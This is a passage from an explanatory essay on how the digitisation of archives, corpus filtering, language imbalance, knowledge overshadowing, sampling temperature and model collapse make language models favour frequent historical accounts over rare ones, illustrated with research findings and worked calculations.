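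- The share of titles with scans falls almost continuously from about 1860, because the press grew faster than the sample. It is lower for London papers than for provincial ones.
- Liberal papers make up about ten percentage points more of the scanned titles than of the titles in the directories. Conservative papers are over-represented by less.
- Neutral and independent papers are under-represented, generally by around five points, although together they were the largest group by the 1890s.

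A newspaper's politics affected which people appeared in it. Words such as "gentry" and "earl" were distinctive of Conservative papers, and "miner" and "joiner" of Liberal ones, while Neutral papers stood out for sport.

The skew was probably accidental. Curators of the early projects wanted long-running, "serious" papers from different regions, and these tended to be partisan. Later projects served people researching their families and towns, and scanned many more Neutral papers, so the collection became more representative as it grew. But the early batches still circulate as separate datasets, and a developer who trains a model on one of them is using the more skewed selection.

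Whether a collection counts as skewed also depends on the standard it is compared with. Beelen and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and at most 1. If 10 per cent of the papers in a collection are Liberal and 90 per cent are Conservative, its divergence from equal shares is about 0.15. If the original press was also split 10 to 90, the collection's divergence from the press is zero. Beelen and colleagues find no overall bias against radical papers in the British scans when the standard is the make-up of the original press, but radical papers are under-represented when the standard gives minority views more weight. Victorian publishers had commercial reasons to write for people with property, so even a proportional sample of the press would under-represent the working class.

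### From scan to corpus

A scan is a picture, which optical character recognition (OCR) software turns into text. Beelen and colleagues noticed many more OCR errors among the distinctive words of Liberal and Neutral papers than among those of Conservative and Independent ones, and more in cheap papers than in expensive ones. They suggest poorer paper and ink may be part of the reason. An article in a cheap newspaper can therefore be in a database and still be hard to find or learn from.

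Copyright and paywalls further limit which texts are freely available. Most readers outside the British Library need a subscription to use the British Newspaper Archive. Copyright most affects books from the twentieth century, so open collections are strongest on the nineteenth. Much of the free text about later events comes from interested parties, such as state media, or from people writing long afterwards.

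Outsiders know little about what commercial developers' crawlers collect, but more about the filters developers apply afterwards. A quality filter is typically a small program that scores each page by its resemblance to text its designers consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a replica of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, matched to local income through the schools' postcodes. The filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier places. Such a filter could reject a striking worker's letter and keep the company's annual report. Developers have changed their filters since GPT-3, so the study is evidence about a method rather than about any current corpus.

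Filters designed for the web work especially badly on old books. Many pipelines keep only English text, and Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that this would discard half of the large Harvard collection they work with. Identifying a book's language can also introduce errors. One Harvard volume catalogued as Latin contained about 61 per cent French and 38 per cent Latin, apparently because it was a translation printed with the original.

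Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, stops a much-copied encyclopaedia paragraph from counting hundreds of times, which should help rarer accounts. But it works by comparing wording, so a hundred websites that tell the same story in their own words all stay in. It may also reduce a newspaper report that forty other papers reprinted to a single copy, and historians would then lose evidence of how far the news travelled. Lowry-Duda and colleagues also warn that deleting repeated passages breaks books into fragments.

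Small differences at each stage can add up. Suppose equal numbers of documents give each of two accounts of the shooting at Varn. At each of five stages, 80 per cent of the documents with the first account get through, but only 60 per cent of those with the second. At the end, 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the first group remain, and 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent, of the second. The first account is now about four times as common. This happens only if every stage favours the same account, and real stages may not. In the British case, digitisers chose too many Liberal papers, but the OCR software then garbled Liberal papers more than Conservative ones.

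### Library books as training data

Adding books can improve a corpus of web pages, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) made this much easier by releasing the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens, that Google had scanned from Harvard Library's collection since 2006. The release supplies 97.7 per cent of the training text for TypewriterLM, a model trained only on English from before 1913, and part of the text for talkie-1930, whose corpus stops before 1931. The training text of such models excludes a century of later retellings, so historians could compare their accounts of, say, the French Revolution with those of ordinary models to see which parts of the story are recent.

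The version that Lowry-Duda and colleagues released in August 2026 lets developers decide what to leave out, because the software labels most of the text that a standard filter would delete. It marks the language of each of 1.39 billion paragraphs, flags passages that recur elsewhere, and separates title pages, indexes and bibliographies from the main text. Developers can use these labels to select only English prose or to find where a passage recurs. The software removes page numbers and running headers, but the unmodified text remains available in the earlier release.

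About 60 per cent of Harvard's scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920. Another third has no usable date, so the proportion among dated books is nearly nine in ten. English accounts for 44 per cent of the tokens, German for 17 and French for 14. There is more Latin than Spanish. Subject coverage is harder to judge, because only 43 per cent of the volumes came with any subject heading. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a classifier to assign subjects, mainly from titles, authors and dates. It put 24 per cent of the collection under language and literature, 13 per cent under law and less than 1 per cent under the history of the world outside the Americas. No librarian has checked these labels volume by volume. The last figure may also understate how much of the collection is useful for history, since books of sermons or statutes can be historical sources.

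Cargnelutti and colleagues also warn users about racist and colonial attitudes in the text. Adding nineteenth-century books to a corpus gives a model much more evidence about how educated Europeans and Americans then saw the rest of the world. It adds far less writing by the people they described, so it may deepen some of the silences Trouillot wrote about.

### Languages with many speakers and few pages

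The imbalance between languages on the web is larger still. Khanna and Li (2025) report in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that Javanese, with over 69 million speakers, has very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large presence. Javanese has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic.

They then gave each of 7,613 living languages two scores. "Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with how securely people pass the language on to their children. "Digitality" combines a language's presence in 159 billion crawled web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles and several catalogues of datasets, models and language archives. Splitting both scores into high and low gives four groups. About 33 per cent of languages are high on both, 36 per cent are low on both, and 6 per cent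 have more presence online than in daily life. The remaining 27 per cent, which Khanna and Li call "Invisible Giants", are strong in daily life but almost absent online. These languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas.

The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic is convincing, but the group sizes are less reliable. Khanna and Li say they split each score at the median, which should leave no more than half of the languages on the high side, but their figures put 60 per cent on the high side for vitality. They also describe the Invisible Giants as languages spoken by millions. Two thousand languages with at least two million speakers each would need four billion people, so the description can only fit the group's largest languages or the group as a whole.

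Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial governments, which ranked languages, and to later institutions, which built keyboards, dictionaries and software for the favoured ones. The map fits this explanation, but present-day income and internet access could also explain it, and a single snapshot cannot separate the two explanations.

A missing language matters for history mostly because the accounts of the people who wrote in it are missing too. Plenty of text about colonial Java exists in Dutch and English, much of it by officials, traders and missionaries. A model could therefore answer questions about Java fluently, and in Javanese if it translates well enough, despite being trained on few accounts that Javanese people wrote for each other.

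### Wikipedia's version of the past

Wikipedia is useful for measuring coverage because its text is open and it has separate editions in hundreds of languages. For *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017) started with the article on the history of each of the 193 United Nations member states, in up to 30 editions, and followed every link in it. This produced 773,121 articles. They extracted every number from 1000 to 2016 in these articles and treated it as a year, which gave about 17 million dates.

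Between 60 and 80 per cent of the dates fell after 1800, and very few fell before 1500. Apart from the most recent years, the peaks were the Napoleonic Wars and the two World Wars. Coverage of countries was also uneven, with 14,927 articles connected to the history of Italy and 394 to that of Micronesia.

To find the periods that get extra attention in each country's history, the researchers pooled the dates from all countries and randomly drew as many as the country had. They repeated this 1,000 times. For each decade, they subtracted the average number of dates in the draws from the country's real number, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the draws to get a score. A high score means that the decade gets more attention in that country's history than in the histories of all countries combined. European countries had high-scoring decades throughout the millennium, while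 Oceania and the pre-Columbian Americas had far fewer.

The method exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. All 30 editions were in languages native to Europe, so the counts leave out Chinese, Arabic and Hindi Wikipedia. Searching for years also misses history that people date by reigns or generations, and many of today's states did not exist before 1800. The figures are also almost a decade old. Still, the editions, which anyone can copy for free, leaned strongly toward recent, European and violent events, and a model trained on them would have learned the same bias.

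The editions agreed fairly well about which periods matter, but they differ more in how they describe battles. For *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) collected 16,058 articles from 20 editions, covering 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English, extracted who did what to whom in each sentence, and used a list of about 1,700 verbs to score how much power and initiative each side seemed to have. In "the brigade defeated the rebels", for example, the brigade scores higher on both.

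In articles about wars their own language community had fought in, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their side as having more power and initiative than the enemy, and the English edition portrayed its side as having more initiative. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions did the reverse. They often describe their own side as resisting and defending, or as failing and unable, which Xia and Gomez-Zara summarise as "we resisted, but ultimately failed". In White's terms, these editions lean toward tragedy. When a war didn't involve their communities, the editions described its battles in very similar ways.

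Much of the difference reflects who won the battles. Across the 20 editions, the gap in power between the two sides had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of battles that the community had won. An accurate account of a defeat will describe the enemy winning. Some differences between editions remained after the researchers allowed for the result of each battle, but they took the results from English Wikipedia, which may not agree with the other editions about who won. They also left out wars in which opposing sides shared an official language. This excluded most civil wars, where the disagreement may well be sharper.

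Training data drawn from many language editions therefore includes several accounts of the same battle. If the data is mostly in English, it contains mainly the English account of wars that English-speaking countries fought, and something close to the common version of most other wars.

### Mistaking the collection for the model

In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, an audit of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art published in September 2026, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi identify a problem with detecting bias from a model's behaviour. Museums may hold women's work mainly as textiles and drawings, and men's as large oil paintings. If a model simply rates oil paintings higher, it will appear to be biased against women. A correction aimed at gender would miss the cause, which would be the mix of objects that curators acquired combined with the model's preference for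 certain materials.

Singh and colleagues tested whether two versions of CLIP, a kind of model that scores how well a caption fits an image, rate men's and women's art differently. For 743 works by named artists, they compared the scores for captions such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" with those for captions such as "a minor, forgettable work of art". Men's and women's works received nearly the same scores, before and after the researchers allowed for material, century and the shape of the picture. All these factors together explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The researchers conclude that the test is too crude to prove that the models are fair.

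The audit found no apparent bias that curation could explain away, and it could hardly have found any, because paintings made up about three-quarters of the works in the sample for both men and women. Its warning is logically sound, but this sample does not demonstrate it.

The audit also left out 618 of its original 1,500 objects, or 41.2 per cent, because the software could not assign a gender to the artist. Singh and colleagues argue that this removes the anonymous domestic work in which women's labour is most likely to be hidden. That is plausible, although the excluded objects also include works by named artists whose names were unisex, Latinised or unfamiliar to the software. The figures are also inconsistent, because the paper lists no paintings among the 618 excluded objects but counts 1,094 in the whole sample, which is more than the 882 works by artists of known gender.

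An auditor could make the same mistake with a chatbot as with CLIP. Suppose a model's answers about Victorian politics draw on Liberal newspapers at a rate ten percentage points above those papers' share of the titles in Mitchell's directories. A model that reproduced the British scans exactly would show the same surplus, because the scans contain it, but the auditor could mistake it for a political preference in the model.

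### What a count can establish

A count of the documents in a model's training corpus shows the limit of what the model could have learned from it. A model cannot recall a diary that was never in the corpus. If the corpus held thousands of pages on a subject, though, missing training data is unlikely to explain why the model leaves that subject out. For most commercial models, outsiders can only estimate the limit, by counting public collections that resemble the corpus. The limit does not apply to documents that a model finds by searching, such as the thesis that led GPT-6.2 Astra to Chabot's diary.

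More documents about a fact generally make a model more likely to recall it, but counts alone do not predict what the model will say. Two facts that appear in the same number of documents may not be stated equally clearly, and post-training and sampling also affect the answer. Measuring the effect of document count takes experiments that vary the number of documents and keep everything else the same.

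## Controlled experiments on why frequent accounts dominate

The most direct test of whether the number of documents about a fact matters is to delete some of them and train the model again. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this with a large web corpus in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Other researchers have since built corpora of invented statements to control exactly how often each one appears.

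### Recall and the number of documents

Before deleting any documents, Kandpal and colleagues measured how closely correct answers correlated with document counts in existing models. For each trivia question, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents in the model's training corpus that mention both the subject, Dante, and the answer, Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did. The rare questions were not simply harder, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

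The count is crude. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

For the deletion experiment, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document they had linked to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. The deletions made little difference on questions with few documents, because the first model could hardly answer those either. This is good evidence that having relevant documents in the training data causes recall, but the experiment compared all of the documents with none, so it cannot show how much the hundredth or thousandth document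 adds.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both names, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. Even if a million documents mention a general, that may not help a model recall a massacre that only three of them connect with the general. Collecting text from more places may not help much either, because facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five separately collected corpora, the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97.

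Names and dates are especially prone to error because a model cannot work them out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the term "arbitrary facts" for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and notes that models seldom get the frequently mentioned ones wrong. When a fact is rare, models often invent an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on nonexistent concepts, reports that they treat these much as they treat rare real ones, which fits the invented diary from Saipan.

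Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching people on rare questions would take more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters. Later work is less discouraging. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a scholarly index, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60 per cent of the variation:

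quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* + constant)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If one topic has a tenth as many works as another, the sum in brackets is 0.46 lower. A model needs about twice as many parameters to make up the difference, since 10^(0.46/1.48) is roughly 2.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. That is far larger than any model they tested, but 20,000 times smaller than the 2023 estimate. The two estimates are for different tasks, and both extend a trend well past the data. Smith and colleagues also could not see the models' training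 corpora, so they used the number of works in the index as a proxy for the number of training documents.

The smallest models show that a model may write frequent items when it cannot recall specific ones, much as the well-known battle took the place of missing details about Setsuko S. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

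### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

A model that cannot answer a question may still have learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four ways without the surrounding text. Two of these questions were reversed. For example, instead of asking where the band Oasis played its first concert, a reversed question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model usually answered all four questions correctly.

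GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without first writing out intermediate steps. Writing out these steps let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. In the leading models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

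This suggests that Waddington's forestry result, in which four models left out Indigenous practices but supplied them on request, was not a fluke. A request for a general account of forest management contains few words that would prompt a model to recall the less familiar material. The same evidence also suggests that such omissions often come from how the model retrieves what it learned, rather than from the corpus.

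The finding has limits for historians, though. Every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, so even the obscure ones were much more likely to appear in training data than the contents of a privately printed diary. The storage test may also credit a model with facts it hasn't stored, because the preceding text may help it guess them, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from context.

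### One account in place of another

A model may also answer with a true statement about a different event. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call this knowledge overshadowing. It happens when a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Suppose that a corpus describes two invented revolts:

- In 1831 the weavers of Brenn rose against the grain tax, and the rising ended in an amnesty.
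- In 1831 the weavers of Tolm rose against the grain tax, and the rising ended in a massacre.

The shared wording is everything except the town's name and the ending. The distinctive wording is a single word, "Brenn" or "Tolm". Overshadowing occurs if a model gives too little weight to the name "Tolm" and completes the sentence with "an amnesty". Every sentence in the corpus was true, but the model has combined two of them into a false one that omits the deaths at Tolm.

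Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate, *R* = *HR*/*RR*. *HR* is the probability that the model gives the frequent ending when asked about the rare event, and *RR* is the probability that it gives the frequent ending when that ending is correct. If a model writes "an amnesty" for Brenn 90 per cent of the time and for Tolm 45 per cent of the time, *R* is 0.5. Dividing by *RR* adjusts for models that have barely learned about Brenn and so have little to confuse Tolm with.

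Real text expresses the same fact in too many ways for anyone to count them all exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore made up "sentences" from randomly chosen tokens and trained models from scratch on nothing else. For every rare statement, the corpus held 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 frequent ones that shared most of its tokens but had a different ending. With sentence length and model size fixed, the error rate followed a logarithmic law:

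*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c)

*P* is the popularity ratio, the number of frequent statements for each rare one. The constant α sets how steeply errors rise, and *P*c is the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero.

Under this law, multiplying the ratio of Brenn accounts to Tolm accounts by a given factor always adds the same amount of error. Going from 2 to 10 accounts of Brenn for each account of Tolm adds α log 5, and so does going from 10 to 50, although the second step takes 40 more accounts of Brenn instead of 8. If a corpus holds 100 accounts of Brenn and 2 of Tolm, adding 8 about Tolm lowers the ratio from 50:1 to 10:1, and adding another 40 lowers it to 2:1. If the law held for real corpora, digitising those first 8 documents would remove as much error as digitising the next 40.

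The law predicts negative error below *P*c and has no upper limit, so it cannot hold at every ratio. Within its range, it fits some tasks better than others. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same group had trained existing models further on invented events and asked them where or when each event happened. The table compares the error rates for Llama-2-7B with a logarithmic line drawn through the results at the lowest and highest ratios.

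| Popularity ratio | Place: measured | Place: on the line | Date: measured | Date: on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 25:1 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| 50:1 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 70.5% |

The results for places fit the logarithmic law almost perfectly. For dates, the errors grew slowly at first and then faster than a logarithm, so the first few extra documents about a neglected event might help even more than the law implies.

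The length of the shared wording matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that *R* also rises with the logarithm of the ratio between the length of the whole prompt and the length of its distinctive part. If each word is one token, the sentence about Tolm has 16 tokens before its ending and only one is distinctive, so the ratio is 16. Replacing "Tolm" with "Tolm in the northern marshes" gives 20 tokens, 5 of them distinctive, and the ratio falls to 4. Events that writers describe in stock phrases should therefore be easier to confuse. Emplotment may add to the problem, since two revolts told as the same kind of story will share more wording, but none of these experiments tested that.

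Unlike ordinary forgetting, overshadowing can displace a fact that is not rare in absolute terms. A revolt described in a hundred thousand documents could overshadow a similar one described in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues saw such a case in DeepSeek-V3. When they asked who wrote a paper whose title began "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", the model named Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws.

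In the random-token experiments, each frequent statement had its own distinctive tokens, and only the ending was the same. A historical equivalent would be weavers rising in fifty towns and every town except Tolm receiving an amnesty. This affects what the law means for history, because the experiments test whether a common pattern swamps an exception, which is not quite the same as a famous event swamping an obscure one. The common pattern may be the greater worry for historians, since a model could give an event the usual ending instead of its own.

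### How overshadowing comes and goes during training

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked overshadowing during training, using similar random-token corpora and models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *R* often climbed to nearly 100 per cent early in training and eventually fell to zero.

They attribute this to the share of the training penalty that comes from the rare statements. Suppose there are 100 statements with the frequent ending and one with the rare ending. At first the model predicts all of them badly, so the frequent ones account for about 99 per cent of the total penalty, and training mostly improves the predictions for those. Later the model may give each frequent ending a probability of 0.999 and the rare one only 0.01. If the penalty is −log *p*, using natural logarithms, the 100 frequent statements now contribute about 0.1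 in total and the rare one contributes 4.6. That is 98 per cent of the remaining penalty, so training now mostly improves the prediction for the rare statement.

To see what changed inside the models, Huang and colleagues traced circuits. A circuit is the small set of a model's components and connections that most affects a given answer. They focused on attention heads, which control how strongly one token influences the processing of another. When overshadowing declined, heads that gave heavy weight to the distinctive token appeared in the circuit, and when overshadowing grew, some of those heads dropped out. In one example, a model with 410 million parameters gave the wrong ending, but a pruned version that kept only the most relevant connections gave the right one. The full model had learned the rare ending, but other parts of the model were suppressing it. This agrees with Calderon and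 colleagues' finding that models store many facts they cannot recall.

If overshadowing can fall to zero, the logarithmic law may describe how far a model has got in training as well as what its corpus contains. This is only partly reassuring, because Huang and colleagues trained their models on the same few statements many times, whereas developers of large models have usually trained them on most documents only once or a few times. Recovery also took longer when the corpus was bigger, because there were more rare statements to learn. A real corpus has vastly more of them, and training may end before the penalty from any particular one has had much effect.

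### Whether larger models help

The experiments seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues, found that larger models recall more rare facts. Among the references that models recalled correctly in Smith and colleagues' experiment, the typical paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more prone to overshadowing, because they generalise faster from the common pattern.

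The evidence that model size makes overshadowing worse is weaker than it looks. In the 2024 experiments on dates, at a ratio of 10:1, Llama-2-7B made errors 45.7 per cent of the time and Pythia-410M 16.5 per cent. But these models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average error on random tokens rose only from 77.3 per cent for the model with 160 million parameters to 82.1 per cent for the one with 2.8 billion, and at 100:1 the smallest model made more errors than the largest.

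Huang and colleagues' results could reconcile the findings on model size. Their larger models began overshadowing earlier in training but also recovered faster, so whether size appears to hurt or help could depend on when training stopped. The tasks also differ, since recalling a rare paper on a topic mostly requires having stored it, while answering correctly about Tolm requires distinguishing it from Brenn. A larger model can store more about Tolm but may still answer a question about Tolm as if it were about Brenn.

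Current models still make mistakes of this kind with real people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. They gave 2,925 of these puzzles to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, without web access. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. They also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 61 per cent of its mistakes on puzzles where it answered both questions correctly. More reasoning cut its error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent.

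Fame did not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61 per cent of the puzzles, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest. A likely reason is that models learn more facts about famous people, including the ones that rule them out. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors occur when a strong link between a person and a particular prize, post or field overrides the deciding fact. This would fit Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents mentioning two names together matter more than documents about either one. But Hu and colleagues could not count such links in the training data of commercial models, so frequency remains a plausible but unmeasured cause.

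Findings from random tokens are even harder to apply to real history. Documents about a real massacre name its date, place, commanders and victims in many different wordings, and any of these details can help a model tell it apart from other massacres. Some documents also compare the events directly. Both differences should make overshadowing less common than it was in the synthetic corpora. But the imbalance between a famous event and a minor one can be far greater than 100:1.

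Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo, a model with a public training corpus. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By their count, the corpus had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The count must have missed some, because the same answer included Fei-Fei Li. A handful of prompts like this can show that overshadowing happens in an ordinary model, but not how often. The synthetic experiments are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the problem in answers about the past.

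### How generation can amplify a frequent account

A frequent account can become even more dominant when the model writes its answer. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that three accounts of a revolt make up 70, 25 and 5 per cent of a corpus, and that a model assigns them the same probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and then divides each by their sum, 0.555. The accounts' shares of the output become about 88.3, 11.3 and 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that a developer trains a new model only on this output, and that the new model learns these shares exactly and also writes at a temperature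 of 0.5.

| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original corpus | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the first model's output | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| Share of the second model's output | 98.4% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |

Account A begins 14 times as common as account C, and becomes 196 times as common after one round and about 38,000 times as common after two. Sampling alone causes this amplification, since no one has added or removed a document about the revolt and neither model has failed to learn its training data.

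In practice, software applies temperature to each token rather than to whole accounts, so the effect depends on where the accounts diverge. Another setting, nucleus sampling, can exclude an account entirely. The software keeps the most likely next words until their probabilities reach a set total, and discards the rest. If that total were 90 per cent and each account began with a different word, A and B could still appear but C never would. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare facts, lists such cut-offs among the ways a model can lose knowledge it has stored.

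Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, even when the temperature is set to 1. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in the 2025 "Verbalized Sampling" paper that human raters prefer typical text. According to the summary of this finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

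A short calculation shows why this matters. A common method of post-training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. Call the pretrained probability of an answer *p*, the reward *r* and the strength of the penalty β. The best the model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/β). Suppose that raters reward quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α log *p*, where this α measures the strength of their preference for typical text. The new probability is then proportional to

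*p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

Among answers of equal quality, relative probabilities after post-training depend only on the power to which *p* is raised. If α equals β, that power is 2, and post-training squares the probabilities exactly as a temperature of 0.5 does. Even if no rater dislikes account C, a slight preference for what sounds familiar is enough to cause this, provided the penalty is also weak.

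The paper is named after its remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee this way and then picking one at random. The remedy works only if the model still retains the rarer answers.

Researchers call such narrowing mode collapse, which *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines as over-concentration on the dominant patterns in the training data. They disagree about which part of post-training causes it, though the evidence points most consistently to training on preferences. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that every stage reduces variety, starting with training on example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu that found no loss of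 variety at that stage and attributed the collapse to the later training on preferences. After that training, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. This is no loss when a question has one right answer, but it would be on questions that historians still dispute. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that collapse is not inevitable, since some models produce more varied text than the text they should match.

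Post-training can also make an account dominant even if it was never frequent in the pretraining corpus. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in machine-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. That is a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus. A few thousand model answers about the past that share a plot might have a similar influence.

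### When different models agree

A user who suspects that one chatbot is repeating the standard story can ask another, but this helps only if the models differ. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, and the many other metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Among 2,150 answers from the original project, 90.2 per cent used the river and 3.3 per cent used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

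Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the original measurements, in which Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas passed this threshold because they answered the same request. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether models are more repetitive than people.

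For history, one dominant answer with many rare ones is a more hopeful pattern than only two groups of answers, because alternatives exist. Schaeffer and colleagues could make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. Most users won't do that, though, and the river appeared in four out of five answers, close to the 88 per cent that account A reached in the illustration. Asking a second chatbot will usually produce the river again.

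Jiang and colleagues leave open how much of the convergence comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora and found that different collections contain the same facts in much the same proportions, which is one possible cause in pretraining. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore weak confirmation of a historical claim, like agreement among several textbooks that all relied on the same earlier one.

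### Training on text that models wrote

The second round of the illustration assumed that a developer trains a model on another model's output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new corpus, trained the next generation on that corpus, and so on. Rare material disappeared first, and the text later became repetitive nonsense, a process they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

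Random sampling alone can start the loss of a rare account, even at a temperature of 1. If account C has a 5 per cent share and the model writes 20 accounts of the revolt, the chance that none of them is C is 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). If that happens, the next generation has no text to learn C from. A low temperature speeds up the loss.

Other researchers pointed out that developers do not throw away all human text each time they train a model. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept 10 per cent of the original data in every generation. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier text rather than replacing it. The errors then stayed within a limit instead of growing with every generation.

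The illustration gives a similar result. Suppose half of every new corpus is human text, with the original shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the other half is the previous model's output at a temperature of 0.5. The human half always supplies enough of account C to make up 2.5 per cent of the corpus. After a few rounds the shares settle, and C holds about 2.5 per cent of the model's probability but only about 0.09 per cent of what it writes. Because of the human text, people can still get the account by asking for it specifically, but it will appear in only about one in 1,100 answers to an open question.

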